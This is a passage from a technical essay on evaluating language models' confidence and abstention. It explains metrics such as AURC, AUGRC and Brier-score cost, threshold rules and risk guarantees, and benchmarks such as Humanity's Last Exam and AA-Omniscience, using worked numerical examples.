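AURC has the opposite problem, since a more accurate model usually gets a better AURC even if its confidences are no more informative. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv tried to remove the effect of accuracy by subtracting the AURC of a perfect ordering. The difference, called excess AURC, is 0.331 − 0.177 = 0.154 in the example.

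The subtraction doesn't fully work. In a large test, a random order has an excess AURC of about 0.35 if the model is wrong half the time, but only 0.09 if it is wrong a tenth of the time. The confidences are equally useless in both cases. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) therefore divides the excess by the value that a random order would get:

normalized AURC = (AURC − AURC of a perfect order) / (error rate − AURC of a perfect order)

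A perfect order scores 0 and a random one scores 1. The ten answers score 0.48, about halfway between.

Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026), in *When should we trust the annotation?*, used this scale for a program that identifies molecules from mass spectra. The program first predicts a list of chemical features and then ranks candidate molecules by how well they match. Abstaining based on uncertainty about the ranking scored 0.35, while abstaining based on uncertainty about the features scored about 0.92, barely better than chance. Token probabilities in language models have a similar weakness because they reflect wording more than meaning.

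Normalized AURC and AUROC can still rank confidence signals differently. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) compared a score based on token probabilities with a modified version of it, on ten sets of tasks in which a model calls software functions. The differences in AUROC were small, and each version was better on some sets. The modified version had a better normalized AURC on seven sets, tied on two and was worse by 0.01 on one.

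### How much one confident mistake counts

The disagreement is possible because AURC gives extra weight to mistakes at the top of the ranking. A wrong answer with the highest confidence is included at every coverage level, and at low coverage it is one of very few answers. Zhou and colleagues show that AURC is equivalent to a weighted error rate in which each mistake has the weight

−ln(1 − G)

Here G is the share of all answers whose confidence is no higher than the mistake's. A mistake in the middle of the ranking has a weight of 0.69, and one at the 99th percentile has 4.6.

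Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that this can make a worse system look better. Suppose three systems each answer ten questions and give every answer a different confidence.

| Ranks of the wrong answers (1 = most confident) | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.100 |
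| 5 and 6 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.149 | 0.100 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 70% | 0.43 | 0.259 | 0.165 |

The system in the last row makes more mistakes than the one in the first row and ranks its answers less well. It still has a better AURC because the first-row system gets its rank 1 answer wrong.

The last column is Traub and colleagues' alternative, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). It replaces selective risk with the number of wrong answers given divided by the number of all questions, including those the system declined. In the ten-answer example, this generalized risk is 0.1 at coverage 0.4, 0.3 at coverage 0.8 and 0.5 at full coverage. Joining these points to the origin with straight lines gives an area of 0.18. AUGRC also follows directly from accuracy and AUROC:

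AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ (1 − accuracy)²

For the example, this is 0.22 × 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.18. The weight of a mistake is now G, so a mistake near the top counts about twice as much as one in the middle. Improving either accuracy or AUROC while the other stays the same always improves the score.

Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence signals for image classifiers on six datasets. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three signals on five of the datasets. In one case, the system with the better AURC was less accurate and also ranked its answers less well, largely because the other system made a few confident mistakes on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled. This is a concern for language models too, since judge models and answer keys also produce wrong labels, and a few of these among the most confident answers could decide a comparison.

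AURC's heavy weight on confident mistakes is sometimes appropriate. If a user will see only the most confident 5% of answers, mistakes among those answers matter most to that user, although risk at 5% coverage would measure them more directly. Researchers have begun to report AUGRC for language models, as *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) does, but AURC remains common.

### From a penalty to a threshold

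None of these summaries tells a system where to set its threshold. That depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

p − λ(1 − p)

This is at least 0 when

p ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

The system should therefore answer when its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), where λ is the penalty for a wrong answer, and abstain otherwise. With no penalty, it should always answer. The threshold is 0.5 for a penalty of 1, 0.75 for 3 and 0.9 for 9. Chow's rule has the same form.

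With λ = 3, the model in the ten-answer example answers the four questions on which its confidence is 0.9. If those confidences were accurate, it would average 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.6 points per answer, or 2.4 points in total. But three answers are right and one is wrong, so it scores 3 − 3 = 0, the same as if it had abstained on every question. The 2.4-point shortfall is due to its overconfidence.

With a slightly higher penalty of λ = 4, the threshold is 0.8, so the overconfident model still answers all four questions and scores −1. If its confidence had been 0.75, matching its accuracy on these questions, it would have abstained and scored 0.

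AURC and AUROC can't detect this problem because they depend only on the order of the answers, which doesn't change when the confidence is lowered from 0.9 to 0.75. Good ranking is enough for a tester who can choose the threshold from labelled answers, but a system that calculates its threshold from a penalty also needs calibrated confidences.

Abstaining isn't always free, since the user may have to look for help elsewhere. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, include a cost C for declining a question that has an answer. The threshold then becomes

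p ≥ (λ − C) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 3 and C = 2, the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.25.

The penalty can also vary by question, because a wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong algebra answer. AURC counts these errors equally. Lei and colleagues set a separate penalty for each of 15,000 questions by asking language models to compare questions in groups of four and pick the ones where failure would matter most and least. They scored 20 models on the value of their answers and refusals. Qwen3.5 Plus, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiMo V2.5 each got about 61% of the answerable questions right, but their scores ranged from 0.748 to 0.820 on a scale from 0 to 1.

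The unequal penalties may explain only part of that range. Half the questions had no proper answer, because of a false premise or missing information, and the three models differed in how often they declined to answer them. The penalties are judgments about harm, so two people who agree on every probability could still choose different thresholds. A tester who doesn't know the penalty can average over many possible ones, which connects this rule with the Brier score.

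### A threshold with a guarantee

An organization may set a target error rate, say 5%, instead of a penalty, and use a sample of labelled questions to find a threshold that achieves it. The obvious method picks the lowest threshold at which at most 5% of the answers in the sample are wrong. Jürgens and colleagues warn that this ignores chance. A threshold can meet the target because the sample happened to contain few mistakes, and the error rate on new questions will then often exceed 5%.

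Geifman and El-Yaniv's method allows for chance by using an upper limit on the true error rate. Suppose m labelled answers pass a threshold and k of them are wrong. The limit b is the solution of

Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ (m choose j) bʲ (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ

The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer mistakes if the true error rate is b. With δ = 0.05, the limit is the error rate at which k or fewer mistakes would occur only 5% of the time. If 100 answers pass and none is wrong, the limit is still 3%. Lowering it to 1% takes 299 answers without a mistake. In the ten-answer example, one of the four answers at 0.9 is wrong, so the limit is 75%.

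Trying more thresholds makes it more likely that one will look good by chance. The method therefore uses a binary search, which tries about log₂ n thresholds for n labelled questions, and divides δ by the number of thresholds it tries. It aims for the highest coverage at which the limit stays below the target.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this on an image classifier that was wrong about 6.5% of the time. They set a target error rate of at most 1%, guaranteed to hold with 99.9% probability, and chose the threshold on about 5,000 labelled images. On another 5,000 images, the system answered 78.6% of the time, and 0.92% of those answers were wrong. The guarantee doesn't require calibrated confidences. But if the confidences rank answers badly, the system has to answer very rarely to meet the target, or can't meet it at all.

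The guarantee requires the new questions to come from the same source as the labelled ones. Suppose the answers that pass a threshold are wrong 2% of the time on easy questions and 20% of the time on hard ones. If nine in ten of the passing answers in the labelled sample are to easy questions, the selective risk is 3.8%, and a large enough sample will support a guarantee that the risk is at most 5%. If users later ask harder questions, so that half of the passing answers are to hard ones, the risk rises to 11% and the guarantee no longer applies, even though the model and the threshold haven't changed.

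Changing the instructions can also break the guarantee, because the wording of a request can greatly change a language model's stated confidence. After any such change, only labeling a new sample can restore the guarantee. Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only the average over all the answers given. In this example, users who ask only hard questions would get wrong answers 20% of the time from the start.

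### When wrong answers look certain

For some confidence signals, no threshold achieves a low error rate at useful coverage. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues tested entropy-based signals, including semantic entropy, in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026). They used four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, one set of trivia questions and two sets of biomedical questions.

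Many of Qwen3-4B's answers to the trivia questions had a semantic entropy of 0, meaning that every sample agreed, but some of those answers were wrong. A threshold on entropy has to accept or reject all the zero-entropy answers together, just as no threshold could split the four answers at 0.9 in the ten-answer example. If 12% of the zero-entropy answers are wrong, the system can't get its error rate below 12%, however strict the threshold is.

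Phillips and colleagues call the lowest achievable error rate a risk floor. For Ministral 8B on one of the biomedical sets, entropy-based signals couldn't bring the error rate down to 15% without rejecting nearly every question. When the researchers used held-out data to choose thresholds for stricter targets, the error rate on the test questions stayed well above those targets.

They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations to predict whether the answer will be right. Neither signal was better in every case.

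| Model | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 |

On the trivia questions, the two signals were only moderately correlated (0.34 to 0.54), so each contained information that the other lacked. Combining them usually improved the risk-coverage curve and brought actual error rates closer to their targets. The clearest exception was on the hardest set, where adding the probe to semantic entropy didn't reliably help the system hit its target error rates.

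AUROC averages over all pairs of answers, so a model with a respectable score of 0.844 can still make a cluster of confident mistakes. A report on a system meant to run at a 5% error rate should therefore give its coverage at that rate. All four models here were small and the answers were short, so the size of this cluster in the strongest current models is an open question.

### Trained abstention at equal coverage

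Developers can also train a model to decide when to say "I don't know". Comparing such a model with a confidence threshold is difficult because the two may answer different shares of the questions. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first gives fewer wrong answers and the second gives more right ones, but neither fact shows which is better at choosing what to answer. The second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions on which it was most confident.

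Zhang and colleagues therefore compare methods at equal coverage. A trained model has one coverage, so they move the threshold of the other system until it answers the same share of questions, and then compare the error rates. They also split the selective risk at coverage c into parts:

risk = r₀/c − A − ((1 − c)/c) × D

Here r₀ is the error rate of the original model when it answers every question. A is the net number of answers that training corrected, as a share of the answers given. D is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong. In the ten-answer example at coverage 0.4, A is 0 because a threshold doesn't change any answers, and D is 4/6. The risk is 0.5/0.4 − 1.5 × 4/6 = 0.25, as before.

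They applied this to TruthRL, a reinforcement learning method that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The tests used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. Of the questions that TruthRL's models declined, the original models would have got an average of 84.3% wrong. The figure was 59.5% for a threshold on plain token probability and 84.6% for one on semantic entropy. TruthRL still had a lower error rate than the semantic entropy threshold, because its training had also improved the answers.

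This suggests training a model only to answer correctly and using a threshold to decide when it abstains. Zhang and colleagues tested this approach with a probe as the confidence signal and compared it with TruthRL and two other kinds of abstention training. Each row below gives average error rates at the coverage of the model trained to abstain.

| Abstention training | Error rate of the trained model | Threshold on the original model | Threshold after accuracy training |
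|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than applying a threshold to the model they started from. The comparison with TruthRL was closer. Across three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, accuracy training plus a threshold had a lower error rate in 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 percentage points on average. This average advantage came entirely from Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model. On the other two models, the error rate was 0.3 points higher on average.

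The threshold has a clearer advantage in controlling how often a model answers. Under the penalty rule, abstention rewards of 0.5, 0 and −0.5 should lead a model to answer when its confidence is above 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, respectively, so coverage should rise considerably as the reward falls. But TruthRL's coverage with those rewards was 72.7%, 72.7% and 73.9% for Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. A developer could make that model more cautious by adding a threshold, but couldn't easily make it answer more questions.

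A model can also attempt about the right share of questions but choose the wrong ones. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to decide, before answering, whether to attempt a question or hand it to a stronger model. A version of Qwen3-4B trained on worked examples of such decisions chose to attempt 82.4% of mathematics questions. This was close to the 81.8% of all the questions that it could solve in at least one of five attempts. Yet only 79.0% of its decisions were correct, so it would have made fewer mistakes by attempting every question. A version trained by reinforcement learning made the correct decision 87.8% of the time.

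## How the cost of a wrong answer connects the measures

A user who knows the penalty for a wrong answer can work out a confidence threshold for accepting answers. The developer of a popular model has users with many different penalties, and someone running a benchmark may have no particular user in mind. Either can average the loss over every possible penalty, and the resulting formula contains the Brier score.

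### Averaging the cost over all users

Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and an abstention costs γ, which lies between 0 and 1. A user who trusts a confidence of q expects the answer to cost 1 − q, and so accepts it when 1 − q is at most γ. This is equivalent to the earlier penalty rule, with γ = 1/(1 + λ). For example, a penalty of λ = 3 corresponds to an abstention cost of 0.25, and both give a confidence threshold of 0.75.

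Now take one answer with confidence q and label Z, and let every value of γ from 0 to 1 be equally likely. Users with γ below 1 − q abstain and pay γ. The others accept the answer, and pay 1 if it is wrong. The average is

∫ γ dγ (from 0 to 1 − q) + (1 − Z) × ∫ dγ (from 1 − q to 1) = (1 − q)²/2 + (1 − Z) × q

For a right answer, this is (1 − q)²/2. For a wrong answer, it is (1 − q)²/2 + q, which simplifies to (1 + q²)/2. Doubling gives (1 − q)² for a right answer and 1 + q² for a wrong one. The squares are the same ones that make up the Brier score, and the extra 1 for each wrong answer averages to the error rate. For any set of answers, therefore,

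2 × average cost = error rate + Brier score

In the ten-answer example, the number of accepted answers changes at three values of γ.

| γ | Answers accepted | Wrong among them | Cost per question | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 0 | 0 | γ | 0.005 |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | 4 | 1 | 0.1 + 0.6γ | 0.075 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 8 | 3 | 0.3 + 0.2γ | 0.168 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.100 |

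The contributions add up to 0.348. Doubled, that is 0.696, which equals the error rate of 0.5 plus the Brier score of 0.196.

The error rate is the part of the cost that no confidence score could remove. With perfect confidences, a user would accept every right answer and decline every wrong one, at a cost of γ for each wrong one. Averaged over γ, that cost is ½ per wrong answer, or 1 after doubling. The Brier score is the extra cost of imperfect confidences, which decision theorists call regret. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) interprets the Brier score this way. *Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2011) traces the idea to Murphy, the meteorologist who split the score into three parts.

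*The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) averages a similar quantity and rescales it so that perfect confidences score 1. When a model is right half the time, this measure equals 1 minus the Brier score, so the ten answers would score 0.804.

The calculation assumes that a person or program applies the rule, but language models often don't apply it themselves. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) told models the penalty for a wrong answer and let them answer or abstain. As the penalty rose, the models' stated confidence rightly stayed about the same, but they didn't abstain when that confidence was too low to justify answering, and their average score became negative on hard benchmarks.

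### Giving some users more weight

*ECUASn* (Estienne, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) defines a family of such averages, called the expected cost for uncertainty-augmented systems. Each abstention cost γ has a weight proportional to γⁿ⁻¹, where the tester chooses n. With n = 1, all values of γ count equally. With n = 0, the weight is proportional to 1/γ, which gives more weight to users for whom a wrong answer is many times worse than no answer. A very large n puts nearly all the weight on users who would accept almost any answer, so the measure approaches the error rate.

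When a question has many possible answers, a right answer costs (1 − q)ⁿ⁺¹. A wrong answer costs the same amount plus

((n + 1)/n) × (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ)

or, when n = 0, plus −ln(1 − q). The scaling gives a system that always abstains a score of 1 for every n.

| Answer | n = 0 | n = 1 | n = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, confidence 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Right, confidence 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
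| Wrong, confidence 0.6 | 1.32 | 1.36 | 1.01 |
| Wrong, confidence 0.9 | 2.40 | 1.81 | 1.01 |
| Wrong, confidence 0.99 | 4.62 | 1.98 | 1.01 |

The published results for n = 1 fit the identity. On trivia questions, Qwen3.5 9B had an error rate of 0.251 and, using sequence probability as the confidence, a Brier score of 0.132. Estienne and colleagues report a cost of 0.382, which matches the sum of 0.383 except for rounding. With few options, the formula changes because the most likely option can't have a probability below 1 divided by the number of options. On a yes-or-no question, the cost for n = 1 is four times the Brier score.

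The choice of n matters most for confident mistakes. If the wrong answer 4 in the example had a confidence of 0.99 instead of 0.9, the cost would rise from 0.696 to 0.713 with n = 1. With n = 0 it would rise from 0.818 to 1.04, which is worse than never answering. Estienne and colleagues recommend n = 0 where accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences.

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, propose a score that gives q to a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) to a wrong one, which is 1 minus the cost with n = 0. They give every threshold equal weight, as the Brier score does, but they fix the value of a right answer at 1 and let the penalty for a wrong one grow without limit, whereas the Brier calculation fixes the cost of a wrong answer. Giving all thresholds equal weight therefore determines the measure only once someone also decides whether the value of a right answer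 or the cost of a wrong one is the same for every user.

Wu and colleagues' results show how much a few confident errors can matter. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium had nearly the same ECE (68.1% and 68.8%) and AURC (0.75 and 0.74). But their BAS scores were −2.97 and −1.26, because Llama gave more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 1. As with the logarithmic score, that gap depends partly on the maximum confidence allowed. Wu and colleagues cap confidence at 0.9999, so a wrong answer given with certainty scores −8.2. With a cap of 0.999, it would score −5.9.

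Estienne and colleagues offer the family as a replacement for AURC, which depends only on the order of the answers and so doesn't measure whether users can read the confidences as probabilities. In one test, they recalibrated VGG19, an image classifier that chooses among 100 categories. Its ECE fell from 0.197 to 0.044, and its cost with n = 0 fell from 0.97 to 0.50, on a scale where 1 is the cost of ignoring the image. Its AURC got slightly worse, rising from 0.082 to 0.092. They accept that their measures may not suit a user who will set the threshold by testing it on labelled answers and doesn't need to interpret the confidence.

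### Three systems with the same answers

Suppose three systems give the same ten answers and differ only in their confidences. System A has the original confidences, system B always reports 0.5, and system C halves A's confidences to 0.45, 0.3 and 0.1.

| System | ECE | Brier score | AURC | Error rate + Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (original) | 0.14 | 0.196 | 0.331 | 0.696 |
| B (always 0.5) | 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
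| C (halved) | 0.22 | 0.229 | 0.331 | 0.729 |

B has the best ECE, A has the best Brier score, and A and C have the same AURC. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) points out that the results for ECE and AURC are not limited to this example.

Each preference makes sense for some user. Someone with an abstention cost of 0.5 who trusts the confidences would accept eight of A's answers, at a cost of 0.4 per question. The same person would accept all of B's answers and none of C's, at a cost of 0.5 per question in both cases. A clinic that always releases the four most confident answers would get one error from A or C, and two on average from B. A manager who adds up the confidences to predict how many answers are wrong would expect 3.6 errors from A, 5 from B and 6.8 from C, and would be right only about B.

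### Repairing the numbers later

People who prefer ranking measures reply that C's fault is easy to fix. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that if the confidences are in the right order, some order-preserving function will calibrate them. For C, that function changes 0.45 to 0.75, 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.1 to 0. C's Brier score falls to 0.175, which is better than A's 0.196 and the same as A would get after its own repair. A repair would do less well in practice, because this one is fitted to the same answers it is scored on.

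No such function can help B, which gives every answer the same confidence. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) points out more generally that order-preserving recalibration can't correct errors in ranking. On this view, ranking is harder to get right than calibration, so it deserves its own measure. Traub and colleagues reject proper scoring rules for selective prediction because these rules also measure calibration, which dilutes the focus on ranking.

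Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give an example that supports this reply. They compared two simple classifiers, a naive Bayes model with the better AUROC (0.79 against 0.67) and a decision tree with the better Brier score (0.24 against 0.33), and calculated the average cost of each under three ways of choosing a threshold.

| Threshold | Naive Bayes | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
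| Set from the cost, trusting the scores as probabilities | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| Set from the cost, using only the ranking | 0.188 | 0.248 |

The decision tree was better for anyone who trusted the scores, but the naive Bayes model had the lowest cost when its thresholds were based on its ranking. Neither AUROC nor the Brier score alone would have been enough to identify the best combination of model and threshold.

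Correcting miscalibrated confidence requires labelled answers, though not necessarily many. Wu and colleagues used isotonic regression, which fits the best non-decreasing function from confidence to accuracy, on five models answering SimpleQA. With 1,000 labelled answers, ECE fell from 61–89% to 1.5–6%. For gpt-oss-120b, 50 labels worked almost as well as 1,000, but with ten, ECE was still 24%.

Recalibration removed the harm from overconfidence, but the confidences were still of little use for choosing answers. All five BAS scores rose to about 0, the score for abstaining on every question. The models were right less than a fifth of the time and their confidences were weak at ranking right answers above wrong ones, so the calibrated confidences were mostly too low to justify answering.

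The reply is weaker when the questions change. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that corrections fitted on one set of mathematics questions, or on one model, transferred unevenly to others. A hospital that keeps labelling its own cases can correct the model's confidences as often as it needs to. Users of a public chatbot usually can't, so they need the confidences to be right as given.

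### Choosing a measure

Flores and colleagues sort measures by whether each decision is independent or must fit a quota, and by whether the tester knows the threshold. The same distinctions apply to a model's answers.

| How people will use the confidences | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| To accept or decline answers at a known abstention cost | Average cost at that γ |
| To accept or decline answers at unknown costs | Error rate plus Brier score, or n = 0 if confident mistakes could be disastrous |
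| To pick a fixed share of answers to release | Selective risk at that coverage |
| To pick a share that varies | AURC or AUROC |
| To predict error rates for groups of answers | ECE, reported with a ranking measure |

When the abstention cost is known, an average over all costs can obscure how well a system performs at that cost. Subramani and colleagues give the example of a system with a confidence of 0.75 in every right answer and 0.25 in every wrong one. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, it gives every right answer and abstains on the rest, but with a threshold of 0.9 it never answers, even though its ECE is 0.25 in both cases.

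Researchers rarely choose measures this way. Flores and colleagues used a language model to classify the measures in 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences in 2024. Accuracy appeared in more than half of the relevant papers at two of the conferences, while fewer than 15% used the Brier score and fewer than 5% used the logarithmic score. Yet developers commonly train models with such scores.

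Averages over every possible use also include uses that nobody has in mind. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) shows that AURC estimates the expected error rate when someone picks the coverage at random, with 2% as likely as 90%. Medical statisticians have similarly objected that the Brier score averages over costs that no clinician would consider plausible. Flores and colleagues address this by averaging only over a plausible range of costs.

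Restricting the range of abstention costs can reverse a comparison between systems. Suppose all users of systems A, B and C have abstention costs between 0.05 and 0.30, so that a wrong answer is between about 3 and 20 times as bad as no answer. The confidence of B and C never reaches these users' thresholds, so both systems always abstain, at an average cost of 0.175. A has the best Brier score of the three, but its average cost is higher, at 0.191, because users with abstention costs between 0.1 and 0.25 accept the answers to which it assigns an overconfident 0.9.

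## Benchmarks of stated confidence and abstention

A few benchmarks supply most published figures on how well current models indicate when they are likely to be wrong. In some, the model states a confidence with each answer. In others, it can decline to answer, and the tester counts right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. The questions, the prompt and the scoring rule all affect the result, sometimes as much as the model does.

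### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions, of which 41% are in mathematics and the rest range from chemistry to classics. About a quarter are multiple-choice, and the others need a short exact answer. Nearly 1,000 specialists wrote the questions, competing for $500,000 in prizes.

The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe the test procedure in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Testers prompt the model for an explanation, an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. A judge model, OpenAI's o3-mini, compares the answer with the key and extracts the confidence. The testers then calculate accuracy and RMS calibration error, in percentage points.

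If a reply doesn't state a confidence, the judge records 100%. This rule can greatly increase the RMS calibration error, because squaring gives extra weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a model gets 10% of the questions right and is perfectly calibrated, except that it leaves out the confidence in a tenth of its replies. Those replies are scored as 100% confident but are only 10% accurate, a gap of 0.9. They raise the RMS calibration error from 0 to √(0.1 × 0.9²) = 0.28.

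Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the page that hosts the leaderboard, reports that models had accuracies below 10% and calibration errors above 80% when the benchmark was first published. A few months later, *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, 2025) reported significantly lower errors for o3 and o4-mini. The table shows how the results have changed since. The names of the 2026 models come from a list of results dated 1 May 2026 in the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*. The two entries that now lead are not on that list.

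| Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | 84 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | 88 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 |
| Leaderboard, second place | 46.5% | 20 |
| Leaderboard, first place | 54.8% | 39 |

Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the RMS calibration error, so the average confidence of the most accurate entry is at most 94%, and that of the second at most 67%. The most accurate entry's error of 39 is still high, since a model with the same accuracy that always stated 100% confidence would have an error of 45.

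The second-place model and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview are almost equally accurate, so the difference between their calibration errors, 20 and 51, must come from the confidences they state. The leaderboard ranks models by accuracy, so its ranking does not reflect this difference.

### Questions chosen because models failed them

Before submitting a question, contributors had to try it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and also on two more OpenAI models if it had no images. An exact-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. Contributors logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 passed. Expert reviewers chose the final questions from those.

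A filter like this can make a perfectly calibrated model look badly overconfident. For example, a model that answers 70,000 questions with a confidence of 0.81 each and gets 81% of them right has a calibration error of 0. It gets about 13,000 wrong. If the organizers keep only those questions and the same model answers them the same way again, its accuracy is 0 and its confidence is still 0.81, so its calibration error rises to 81 percentage points.

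The four models in the first rows of the table were used to filter the questions, and their errors of 83 to 89 aren't far above 81. They got a few questions right mainly because their answers vary from one attempt to the next. We can't tell from these figures how much of the apparent overconfidence came from the models and how much from the selection, because nobody published the models' confidences on the removed questions. The real filter also required several models to fail at once, so the 81 is an illustration, not an estimate.

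Choosing questions that older models failed also affects the results of newer models if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a new model answers 1,000 questions with 80% confidence and gets 800 right. An older model fails 300 of these questions, of which the new model got 150 right and 150 wrong. On an exam built from those 300, the new model would have 50% accuracy and 80% confidence. If the two models' errors were unrelated, the new model would have got 240 of the 300 right, and its accuracy would still be 80%.

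The measured error is still valid for the questions in the exam, and someone who consults a model only after other models have failed will meet the same overconfidence. Because of the selection, however, the error is a poor guide to how a model behaves on ordinary questions. A model could also correct for the selection by recognizing the style of question and lowering its confidence. Developers can encourage this now that most of the questions are public.

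The selection effect may persist as the original models become obsolete. On 17 September 2026, Scale Labs announced a new version of HLE-Rolling, a regularly updated edition of the exam. Its organizers had replaced some easy questions with harder ones from a private set. If "easy" meant that current models could answer them, the organizers filtered out questions in a similar way, this time using current models.

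### Disputed answer keys

The filter also lets through faulty questions. If the answer key is wrong, a model's correct answer doesn't match it, and the question looks too hard for the model. Suppose 30 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong key and models solve 81% of the other 970. About 184 sound questions pass the filter along with all 30 faulty ones, which raises the share of questions with wrong keys from 3% to 14%.

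The organizers did not expect reviewers to check every solution in full. After release, they paid for reports of errors and removed the affected questions. The HLE Contributors Consortium estimates that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers, based on an audit of 200 questions. A separate review of questions in biology, chemistry and health found about 18% disagreement, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question. Disagreement doesn't prove that an official answer is wrong. In several cases, one reviewer knew of supporting evidence that the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper.

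Wrong answer keys, like a faulty judge, make a model look more overconfident than it is. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *HLE-Verified* by correcting the exam. Their experts accepted 668 questions, corrected 1,143 (some only in the written solution) and could not settle the remaining 689. The researchers then ran the same models on the original and corrected versions of the text-only questions. The last two columns below cover only the items whose question or answer changed. Judging from the changes in accuracy, these seem to be about a quarter of the set.

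| Model | Error, original exam | Error, repaired exam | Error, changed items before | Error, changed items after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 32 | 59 | 27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45 | 36 | 63 | 28 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56 | 46 | 70 | 28 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56 | 49 | 74 | 45 |
| Grok 4.1 | 73 | 63 | 83 | 47 |

Repairing the faulty questions lowered calibration error across the whole exam by 7 to 10 points and raised accuracy by 8 to 12 points. Faulty questions therefore explain part of the measured overconfidence, but most of it remained after the repairs.

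The models' confidence seems to have reflected some of the faults. For questions with faulty wording, it was on average 2 to 11 points higher after the repair. This change is small, so low confidence would be a weak way to find faulty questions.

The repairs may have favoured the models. Frontier models attempted each question eight times to help reviewers find suspect answer keys, and models also suggested corrections, although experts made the final decisions. The team works at Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those tested. After the repair, GPT-5.2 got 52% of the changed items right but 43% of the whole exam, and the other models in the results also did better on the changed items. This could mean that some keys were changed to match the answers models tend to give. But the filter would also produce this gap, because it lets through easy questions with wrong keys, which become easy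 again once someone corrects the keys.

*AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a results page from the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, also lists HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions from the exam. Claude Fable 5.2 gets about 80% of those right, so current models can score higher on this kind of material than the 54.8% on the older leaderboard.

### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience is the same company's test of whether models decline questions they can't answer. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). A program wrote the questions from authoritative publications and discarded those that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models. The answers are short facts, such as a date or a name.

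The model has no search tools. The prompt instructs it to answer only if it is confident and states that declining is better than being wrong. A judge model puts each reply into one of four classes. For a question that asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, the judge would mark 24.8 as right, 25 as partly right, 28.0 as wrong, and "I'm not certain" as not attempted.

The two main scores are

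net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / (all questions)

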